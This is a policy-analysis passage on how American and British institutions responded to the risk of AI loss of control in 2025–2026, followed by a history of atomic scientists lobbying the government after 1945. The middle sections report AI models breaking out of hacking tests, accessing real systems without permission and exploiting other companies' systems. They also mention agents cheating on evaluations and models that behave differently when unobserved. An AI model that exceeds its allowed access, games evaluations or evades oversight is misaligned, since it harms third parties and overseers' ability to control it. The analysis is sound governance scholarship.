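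The guidance appeared after that summer's breakouts, which had shown that uncontrolled agents were a risk. Preparation had begun earlier. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people that covered unintended actions as well as attacks and misuse. The center has also published a research post on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a small and well-documented kind of misalignment.

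### The two bodies in late 2026

| | AISI | CAISI, later CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated mandate | Serious risks with security implications, including risks from the models themselves | "Demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, plus adversaries' AI |
| Money | About $80 million a year, with £120 million more promised | $10 million a year |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, and interrupted in fall 2026 | Voluntary agreements with five American companies |
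| Published work on loss of control | Self-replication tests and grants for alignment research | Guidance on control incidents and a post on cheating |
| Openness | Publishes studies of what models can do | Publishes methods, but has stopped releasing its reports on models |
| Legal standing | A directorate of the science ministry | A unit of the Commerce Department |

The public pages of AISI and CAISI give only a rough idea of what share of each body's publications deals with loss of control, because home pages and news lists record what an institution wants to promote that month. In early December 2026, NIST's list of AI news had six items whose summaries named CAISI, and only the October guidance was clearly about control. AISI's home page in October featured a study of hacking, a study of persuasion and a partnership with Google DeepMind. Judged by these pages alone, AISI would look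 no more interested in loss of control than CAISI, even though AISI has tested for self-replication and paid for alignment research.

Neither body can make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI relies on the goodwill of AI companies and that changing this would require legislation. Andy Burnham prefers to settle international principles before a British AI law, so AISI is unlikely to get that power soon. In Washington, the House science committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

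Goodwill proved an unreliable basis for AISI's access to new models in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep them from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. The administration relented after 17 days, and companies could again share models with Britain before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

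A second competent tester is an advantage if an escaped AI system is a danger to everyone. The White House instead treated an ally's early access as something to postpone until America had protected itself. Renaming AISI did not prevent this, and there is no sign that it caused it.

The American center's access grew in May 2026, when it reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center has become less independent over the same period. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that the move might let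 politics or deference to industry influence the center's findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more prominence and money.

### Protection and narrowing

The case that security framing protected the institutes is strongest in the United States, where the institute survived under another name after Trump revoked the Biden order that had led to its creation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw its core mission continuing and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. If support was that broad, the institute might have survived unchanged. If a label did save it, that label could as easily have been "innovation", the word Lutnick put in the name, as "security".

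The surviving American center is also rather weak. Its new director lost the job within days in April 2026, the replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Some officials thought an executive order had given the center's work to a new group, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The £120 million promised to AISI would fund the American center for 16 years.

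AISI probably needed less protection. It was founded under a Conservative government and had already survived the change of government in July 2024 with "safety" still in its name.

The evidence that a security mission narrowed the institute's work is stronger in Washington than in London. The American center's mission names misuse and adversaries, and most of its recent work fits that mission. AISI's published reasons were almost as narrow, but its research was broader, which suggests that funding and staff interests can matter more than the wording of a press release. Ministers did narrow AISI's remit by dropping bias and freedom of speech. That change did little harm to advocates worried about loss of control, and may have helped them if it freed researchers to work on the subject.

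Both governments adopted a security mission, so the mission alone can't explain why AISI is now much better funded and more active on loss of control. Other possible causes include the two governments' attitudes to AI safety and the resources each body started with. The security mission could still have had an effect in each country, hidden by the larger effects of these other factors. Detecting it would require a similar institute that kept its old mission under the same government and went through the same events. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, but the Japanese institute, for example, does not answer to Trump or have OpenAI nearby.

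A more practical test would be to count AISI's publications by subject before February 2025 and from then until June 2026. The count would leave out later work, because that summer's breakouts would have drawn attention to loss of control whatever the institute was called. A fall in the share of work on loss of control would support the critics, but a rise would be harder to interpret, because AI agents became much more capable over those 16 months and gave any institute more to study.

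## How the Pentagon, Congress and the White House have acted on loss of control

The safety institutes in London and Washington can test and advise, but they can't compel anyone. Advocates who seek allies in defense want help from people with more power, including the officials who spend the Pentagon's budget, the legislators who set its rules, and a president who can call together the heads of the AI companies. Since late 2025, all of them have had to decide how much it matters if an AI system doesn't behave as intended.

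### The Pentagon's choice of speed

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the military's senior leaders an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, is to become an "AI-first" force in what Hegseth describes as a race. He told the leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

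Hegseth never defined "alignment." The sentence appears in a paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates, so the word could mean agreement between offices before they act. The Decoder, which reported that the Navy has copied the trade-off into its own strategy, interprets alignment as a property of AI systems. That meaning is more likely in a document about AI models, and it implies that Hegseth decided to accept some misalignment.

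The sentence orders nothing by itself. Hegseth's other instructions give it force:

- The military should have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and this is a primary criterion for choosing which models to buy.
- The Pentagon's AI office must measure how quickly seven leading projects put AI into use, and report the results every month.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that do not come from a statute. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where he wants obstacles removed.
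- Within 180 days, Pentagon contracts for AI services must start to include language allowing "any lawful use".

Hegseth did not ask for a measure of alignment to balance these. In the monthly report, an officer who holds a model back because it deceived its testers will look slow next to one who puts a model into use in 20 days.

A critic writing for Inkstick argues that the Pentagon now measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. This is slightly overstated, because Hegseth also wants to measure each system's "mission impact", and a tool that kept failing would score badly on that. But a misaligned model can perform well for a long time. For example, the agent that learned to go to a place instead of a coin succeeded every time until someone moved the coin.

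Hegseth's trade-off may be right for some uses, such as drafting supply orders, where a model's mistakes do little harm and delay is a real problem. But one of the seven projects is to develop AI agents for managing battles, up to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth made a single judgment for both uses, whereas the Pentagon's older system safety standard would have engineers grade the two hazards separately and send the worse one to a more senior official.

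The military has adopted generative AI quickly. According to The Decoder, its shared platform had 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026. NSPM-11, which Trump signed that month, requires AI systems to be controllable but also directs agencies to adopt them without delay.

### What Congress asked for

Three weeks before Hegseth's strategy, Congress gave the Pentagon a more cautious task. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy bill, became law on December 18, 2025. It created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defense officials. LawAI, which analyzes AI law, says the committee will write Pentagon policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks, including those of artificial general intelligence.

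Congress's mandate for a Pentagon steering committee on artificial general intelligence may be the best result that advocates can trace to a briefing. Senator Mike Rounds chaired the March 2025 hearing at which Mitre asked for plans covering loss of control. Four months later, Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee." The bill set the same deadline for starting the committee that Congress later adopted. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported in December that negotiators from both chambers had included a version of the proposal in their compromise text.

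The order of events is consistent with the hearing having mattered, but doesn't prove that it did. Rounds already wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI rapidly, and a committee that studies artificial general intelligence also serves that aim. Other groups were lobbying on the same bill. ARI says it helped save another provision, which requires a common method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses.

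According to Lawfare's summary of the mandate, the committee must forecast how AI will develop, assess adversaries' progress, analyze threats and write policies to reduce risk. Studying adversaries is a separate task, while loss of control would have to be covered under the general heading of risk. The committee's chair has ample room to take up loss of control but could focus on China instead.

According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Pentagon had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, and the committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. It should have met at least twice by now. The report is not yet due, so the committee could be doing its job without having published anything.

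Hegseth's board can waive only requirements that are not in a statute, so it cannot waive the requirement for this committee as it can the rules he wants to clear away. But the committee works under the secretary of defense, and Hegseth has already told the officials who would sit on it which risk to accept.

In other parts of the act, Congress mostly treated AI as a matter of computer security. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that the AI provisions have their own subtitle within a title on "Cyberspace-Related Matters". According to Lawfare, one section directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. That guidance would also help keep dangerous models contained, although Congress intended it to stop spies.

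The committee drafts of the fiscal 2027 act cover autonomous weapons, the purchase of AI and adversaries' AI capabilities, according to LawAI. Rules on autonomous weapons would not apply to a model that escapes from a company's computers, and neither does the Pentagon's weapons directive. Advocates still have reason to watch the bill closely, because Congress passes this package every year and Rounds's idea became law as part of it less than five months after he introduced it.

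Outside the defense committees, at least one legislator has tried to define how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. In June 2026, Rep. Obernolte's office (2026) circulated a draft AI bill that would treat a developer's precautions as adequate if a frontier model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model with $2 trillion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected damage is $1 trillion. It would fail if that chance were 2% or more.

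That approach is more careful than Hegseth's sentence, because somebody would have to weigh the risks of each model. However, the more profitable a model was expected to be, the more danger its developer could impose on everyone else. The fixed limits that Khlaaf and Myers West defend would not loosen as expected profit rose. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of an escape, and a developer would be tempted to choose a low one.

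### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's order on contracts conflicted with limits that Anthropic, a Pentagon contractor since July 2025, already wanted. The company insisted on contractual bans on using its models for domestic spying and autonomous weapons. In the January strategy, Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

In February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on military systems.

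The conflict widened in June, when Trump signed NSPM-11, which orders an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its principles. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports that the administration also applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. The think tank calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

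In August, a federal judge overturned the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, but the ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to buy from the company. The government never cut all its ties with Anthropic. The Commerce Department's testing center updated its agreement with the company in May, during the dispute, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the White House in September to sign Trump's accord on AI safety.

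Hegseth had a serious argument. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and a company that answers to its investors has a weak claim to restrict the military further. A commander also can't rely on a supplier who might object in the middle of an operation. Anthropic could answer that nobody is obliged to sell a product for every legal use, and that the law may lag behind what AI makes possible. Neither argument depends on whether AI systems might escape control.

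The dispute therefore shows a good deal about how this Pentagon treats a supplier that sets limits, but little about how it regards loss of control. Both limits concerned what officials may do with an AI model that works as intended, such as using it to spy on Americans. A model that obeyed both bans could still deceive its developer.

One consequence for advocates is that companies may hesitate to ask the Pentagon for safety limits after the events of February 2026. Suppose a developer finds signs that a model behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being watched, and wants the Pentagon to keep the model away from weapons networks until the developer knows more. On paper, that request is a constraint that may limit lawful military applications, just as Anthropic's two bans were. An official could still agree to it, especially now that NSPM-11 calls for controllable systems.

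The export controls bear on whether officials would ever halt a dangerous American system. The administration used them to force an American company to withdraw two of its leading models, which shows that officials can act quickly when they want to. But the administration's motives are hard to separate from its quarrel with the company, so this is poor evidence that officials would use the same power against an AI system that was slipping out of control.

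### Models that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed the kind of behavior that advocates had long warned about. Most cases began in tests of hacking ability. In these tests, evaluators give a model a task on computers that are supposed to be sealed off, and they often turn off its safeguards to learn how much harm it could do.

On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had accessed real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside firm had misconfigured the test environment, leaving the models connected to the internet. Five days later AISI reported that an Anthropic model, which it had deliberately given internet access, took a series of unauthorized actions during a test. Meta became the third developer to disclose a breach in the same week, Nolan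 (2026) reported in Fortune. An outside firm had also misconfigured that test, and the model found and exploited a weakness in another company's system.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes a break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It was the most serious case OpenAI has found among its own models. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible, so proposals that apply only to released models, such as Ortega's, would not have covered it.

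These cases were rare, and by the standards of Stix and colleagues they look like "deviation", the mildest degree of loss of control. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents involving six runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). That is about one run in 23,500, a low rate but not a comforting one for a company that does so many runs. It is also worrying that nobody seems to have noticed the incidents until Anthropic reviewed past tests.

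People can describe the same incident as a security failure or as misalignment. OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Anthropic blamed both a failure of operational security and its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects to the popular description of agents as "rogue" because it treats software as a person and obscures other issues. This matters in practice because talk of rogue machines can distract from a company that misconfigured a test or knew about an incident for months before disclosing it, as Moody reports OpenAI did in another case.

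How these incidents are described affects which remedy officials choose. A better-sealed test environment would have prevented several of the incidents without changing what the models would do once outside it.

### From the June order to the accord

The White House had begun to change course before any of these disclosures. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. According to the Center for American Progress, this announcement led to an executive order on June 2. Under the order, the administration wrote a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models. It finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

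*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order and NSPM-11 as a turn toward caution by an administration that had left companies relatively free to act as they chose. It also notes that faster adoption of AI is a stated aim of both. The order responded to the danger of cyberattack, which officials already understood, and it was easy to support. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised it, and that Senator Mark Warner, a leading Democrat on intelligence matters, welcomed it while criticizing parts of the administration's approach.

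After the summer's disclosures, members of Congress proposed measures as drastic as a compulsory "kill switch" and a halt to AI development. Trump chose something much lighter. On September 29 he and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

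1. Internal controls to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

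The first layer also commits companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." That wording closely matches the summer's incidents, and Mascellino links it to disclosures by three of the signatories. The commitment covers what a model does against its developer's wishes, with no terrorist or foreign state involved. It also applies during training, when an unreleased model could already escape. The document asks companies to monitor alignment, and the president signed it eight months after Hegseth told the military to accept imperfect alignment.

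The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) also reports that the accord addresses systems that try to preserve themselves without permission. That would bring the accord even closer to addressing loss of control, but none of the wording the newspaper quotes mentions self-preservation.

The accord's weakness is enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still decide how broad and deep their own oversight will be. None of the four layers lets the government stop a project, and the reports go to the company's own board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks,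 who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done.

Basu also mentions a New York Times report, published the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team is of little use if managers can ignore it. The board committee is supposed to fix that, but it helps only if its members are willing to overrule the company's executives.

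On December 3, 2026, the White House added deadlines, saying that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, the same day as the steering committee's report. Because the deadline for hiring auditors is a month earlier, each auditor may at first have to judge a company by rules the company wrote.

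The task force in that headline is probably the one Trump announced in early October. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the director of national intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies, leads it and that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. If it is the same task force, an intelligence chief now oversees the accord. That gives supporters of national security framing a very well placed ally, though the accord consists only of promises.

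### Whether events did more than framing

The main official steps can be set beside what happened shortly before them.

| Step | Date | What came before | Main danger addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | December 2025 | A Senate hearing on artificial general intelligence | Advanced AI in general, including adversaries' progress |
| Pentagon AI strategy | January 2026 | No AI accident or disclosure that Hegseth mentions | Moving too slowly |
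| Executive order on AI security | June 2026 | Anthropic's announcement about Mythos | Hacking |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Models breaking out of tests | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by models |

The timing suggests that the behavior AI companies disclosed moved officials further than advocates' warnings did. Advocates briefed officials in 2024 and 2025, but those years produced only an instruction to test for autonomous malicious behavior, which Trump later rescinded, and a committee with a broad mandate. The accord came two months after Anthropic's first disclosure and names the behavior that the companies had just disclosed. Three weeks later, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center issued joint guidance on control incidents.

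Other explanations are possible. Companies had their own reasons to sign, since a voluntary promise might prevent a law. AI was also becoming more capable throughout the period, so officials might have acted by the fall of 2026 anyway. OpenAI at first took the incidents for a security problem, and it could later recognize misalignment in them because researchers had spent years describing it. Without that work, the accord might have covered only better-sealed test environments.

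The earlier warnings were therefore useful, though not in the way intended. They may have persuaded few officials in advance, but they gave officials an explanation when one was needed. It isn't clear that the explanation had to mention national security. In their own accounts, the companies discuss misalignment and computer security but don't mention national security.

After the incidents, competition with China was still driving an unusually broad consensus in Congress on AI legislation, Newsweek found, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Days after the signing, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down such cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. He was willing to ask American companies to control their models, but not to seek an agreement for China to do the same.

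Some advocates concluded that they needed public pressure as well. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the October issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, covered the accord alongside the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Two years before the accord, Wasil and colleagues had proposed resident inspectors, regular interviews with employees and emergency powers to halt a system. The summer's incidents gave Trump an opportunity to ask for all three, but the four layers include none of them.

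## What atomic scientists gained and lost with the defense establishment after 1945

The atomic bomb physicists' dealings with the American government are the best-documented precedent for what AI safety advocates are trying to do. The physicists went to officials after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, a far greater shock than the AI incidents of 2026. Some advised from inside the government, with security clearances and seats on its committees, while others campaigned in public.

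The bomb program began with a warning about national security, Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which the physicist Leo Szilard drafted. The warning eventually worked, but the program continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the danger that had justified it was gone. Galison and Bernstein (1989) write in *In Any Light*, a history of scientists and the hydrogen bomb, that a project that began out of fear of Germany took on a larger momentum.

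### Two warnings that never reached the president

In June 1945, seven members of the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, asked the War Department to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). They thought a surprise attack would start an arms race and make other countries distrust any American offer to give up the weapon.

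Much of the atomic scientists' case concerned American security. They argued that the United States would be at a disadvantage in an atomic war because so much of its industry and population was crowded into a few cities. They thought other nations might catch up in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Franck and colleagues also had an argument for readers who did not believe in international control. They wrote that if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should keep the bomb hidden for longer to increase its lead. This was a clever way to approach a skeptical general, but it meant accepting that a larger lead was worth having.

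Other scientists helped to defeat the proposal. Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, sat on a government panel with the physicists Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. The panel saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). When Franck took the report to Washington, an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson turned him away, as the Nuclear Museum recounts elsewhere.

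Szilard and 69 co-signers then asked President Truman, in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels and did not pass it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller had meant to collect signatures, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not apply political pressure.

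The petition may have made little difference to the decision even if Truman had read it. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, liked the idea but believed that the military had decided long before. Few of the signers continued in weapons work after the war, some because they could not get a clearance and others because they objected to the work. According to the Nuclear Museum, the petition also arguably contributed to the military's distrust of scientists in the 1950s.

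### Civilian control of the bomb

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public. In October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill, which would have given sweeping powers over atomic research to a part-time commission on which military officers could serve. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings. Many scientists at Chicago and at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, opposed it. In TIME's *The Guilty Men*, some of them talk of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. After a flood of protests from scientists, the House Military Affairs Committee began to overhaul the bill.

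That November, the protesters formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. Its small Washington office had one secretary, but the federation had large allies. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labor federation, among the groups that supported civilian control.

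Senator Brien McMahon offered the atomic scientists a rival bill, with full-time civilian commissioners who would keep the weapons in civilian custody. Groves objected to both provisions, but Congress passed the bill in July 1946. Truman signed it on August 1, creating the Atomic Energy Commission.

The scientists had to accept much that they disliked, including strict secrecy rules and a committee through which the military would advise the commission. The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill* reported that Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied Congress, called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been".

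The federation claims in *Our History* that it was instrumental in passing the act. This may overstate its role, since the May–Johnson bill also provided for a civilian commission of a kind, and many Americans already thought military control in peacetime was contrary to their traditions. The scientists probably deserve more credit for stopping the May–Johnson bill, which had the president's support, than for the contents of the act.

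The atomic scientists won their campaign for civilian control under favorable conditions. They wanted Congress to defeat one bill and pass another, which it could do without Soviet agreement, and their allies had their own reasons to prefer civilian control. But civilian control did not mean fewer weapons, because the new commission's main job was to make them.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan

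The scientists' larger aim was to put atomic energy under international control. Oppenheimer raised this with Truman at the White House on October 25, 1945. Truman said he thought the Soviet Union would never build a bomb, Oppenheimer replied that he felt he had blood on his hands, and Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist". Yet three weeks after the meeting, Truman joined the British and Canadian prime ministers in calling for international control, and within three months Oppenheimer was helping to design it. Melillo (2023), in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*, therefore makes too much of one conversation when it suggests that a more persuasive Oppenheimer might have saved the United States from an arms race.

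He did so on a board of five consultants to the State Department. The chairman, David Lilienthal, ran a federal power agency, and the other three members were business executives. They worked almost full-time for more than seven weeks and had unlimited access to the secret facts. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) say they began far apart and ended in complete agreement. This was the inside strategy at its best, and even Groves, who sat on the committee above them, signed the letter recommending their report.

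Their plan called for an international authority to carry out the dangerous work itself, from mining uranium to producing material that could go into a bomb, and to leave safer research to everyone else. They doubted that inspectors alone could police countries that ran their own atomic plants and had merely promised not to make bombs. Under the plan, if a country built its own plant for any of this work, the plant itself would show that the country was breaking the agreement.

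Under the plan, the United States would share its knowledge in stages. The committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable country up to a year on a five-year bomb program. The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed before controls began. The negotiations had failed by the end of the year.

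Hatz's review shows that scholars still dispute why the plan failed. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the emerging Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Others think that Stalin was determined to have his own bomb and would have rejected any plan. In 1949 a committee of the Federation of American Scientists' Brookhaven members blamed American negotiators for insisting on a take-it-or-leave-it offer (*F.A.S. Newsletter*, 1949).

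Stalin would probably have refused even the scientists' original plan, which asked the Soviet Union to accept controls while the United States kept its bombs for an unstated period. The scientists therefore probably didn't lose a workable plan when Baruch took over and changed it. Oppenheimer's access let him write the first draft of American policy, but it gave him no say over how Baruch negotiated and no influence in Moscow.

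### How the same fear came to support more weapons

While diplomats argued, the scientists tried to frighten the public into supporting international control. Their best-known effort was *One World or None*, a one-dollar book of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and others, published in 1946. It sold 100,000 copies. TIME's *World War III Preview* reported that the book described how a single bomb exploding half a mile above Gramercy Park would kill 300,000 people in New York.

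*One World or None* argued that the knowledge of how to build the bomb could not be kept secret for long and that no defense against the bomb would ever be good enough. In an introduction to a new edition, the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), Ivan Oelrich writes that the book's one great weakness is that its contributors did not foresee the Cold War and seldom mentioned Russia as a possible enemy.

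The federation also asked the advertising industry for help. It had to persuade most of the public. In an October 1945 poll, only 17% of Americans wanted the new UN Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs, while 85% approved of Truman's decision to use them. From late summer 1946, announcers on popular radio programs told listeners that ignorance of atomic energy was like sitting on a keg of dynamite, and urged them to read the newspapers and form discussion groups. But the scientists disagreed about what to ask for, and they could not raise enough money for a pamphlet explaining the issue.

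Melillo concludes that the fear messages backfired because listeners heard about a danger but not about anything they could do to reduce it. That is a fair criticism of the advertisements, but a better campaign might also have failed, because American listeners could not make Stalin admit inspectors.

The scientists' argument also had a weakness that advertising could not fix. They said that one bomb could destroy a city, that there was no defense, and that other countries would soon have bombs. They were experts on all of this, but the policy that followed from it depended on Soviet intentions, which were outside their expertise. People who thought the Soviet Union would accept controls should have concluded that controls were urgent, while those who thought it would refuse could agree with every claim and conclude that the United States needed enough bombs to deter an attack.

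Some atomic scientists supported both weapons research and arms control. In May 1945 James Conant, a chemist and president of Harvard who helped oversee the bomb project, urged all-out research on a far more powerful bomb and an equally urgent push for international arms control. After the Baruch Plan failed, Galison and Bernstein write, many scientists who had hoped for an agreement decided that the United States needed a better arsenal.

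McMahon, the scientists' main ally in the Senate, also came to support building the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, weeks after the news of the Soviet atomic test, he warned of "fatal consequences" if Moscow got it first and called for an effort as urgent as the Manhattan Project. A few months later he pleaded for a spectacular new attempt at peace. He still feared atomic war, but he had lost confidence that an agreement would come in time, and he wanted the weapon in case it did not.

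### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, so designers can make the explosion almost as large as they like. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to begin a crash program to build one. Eight of the nine members met that month, and all eight advised against it.

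The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concentrated effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. But its members objected that the weapon was too powerful for any purpose except killing civilians on a vast scale, and that existing atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. Six of them wanted the United States never to build it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought this could work without inspectors because a test explosion could be detected from far away.

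In the same report, these advisers asked for more bomb material and for atomic weapons suited to the battlefield. Generals listen more readily to an adviser who offers one weapon in place of another than to one who offers nothing, but the bargain produces a larger arsenal of the weapon offered.

Galison and Bernstein criticize the advice because the members wrote it over a hurried weekend and never explained why they now opposed a bomb whose slower development they had supported since 1947. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Fermi and Rabi also did not explain why the United States would need a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union built one, since they thought the United States could respond with atomic bombs.

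The five atomic energy commissioners split over the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal (1949) told Truman in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* that three of them opposed developing it at that time. One of the three, Henry Smyth, argued that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. Gordon Dean disagreed with them, fearing that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a monopoly. He wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly first and build the bomb if that failed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that scientists had no business suggesting strategy, according to the encyclopedia entry *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*.

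On January 31, 1950, Truman announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that work on the bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The scientists had sought such a plan, but nobody expected one soon. The same day, Truman ordered a review of American strategy in light of Soviet atomic weapons. The resulting National Security Council report, *NSC 68*, argued for a large military buildup.

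Historians disagree about whether the advice was sound and whether any scientist's advice mattered. York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judges that Oppenheimer's committee was basically correct. His view carries some weight because he was the first director of the weapons laboratory that Teller had lobbied to create. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes Truman's complaint that the military establishment was "blitzing" him into the decision, but adds that he seems to have had little doubt about the decision itself. Galison and Bernstein write that neither side's scientists swayed him. They also find that the push for the bomb began among scientists such as Teller rather than in the military or industry.

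Both findings can be true. Teller and his allies kept the idea of a hydrogen bomb alive until it reached Truman, but scientists had little control over his decision, which he based on what he already believed about the Soviet Union.

Oppenheimer lost his security clearance for opposing the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended it in December 1953 and, after a hearing the next spring, declared him a security risk by four votes to one. Its chairman by then was Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who had supported developing the bomb in 1949.

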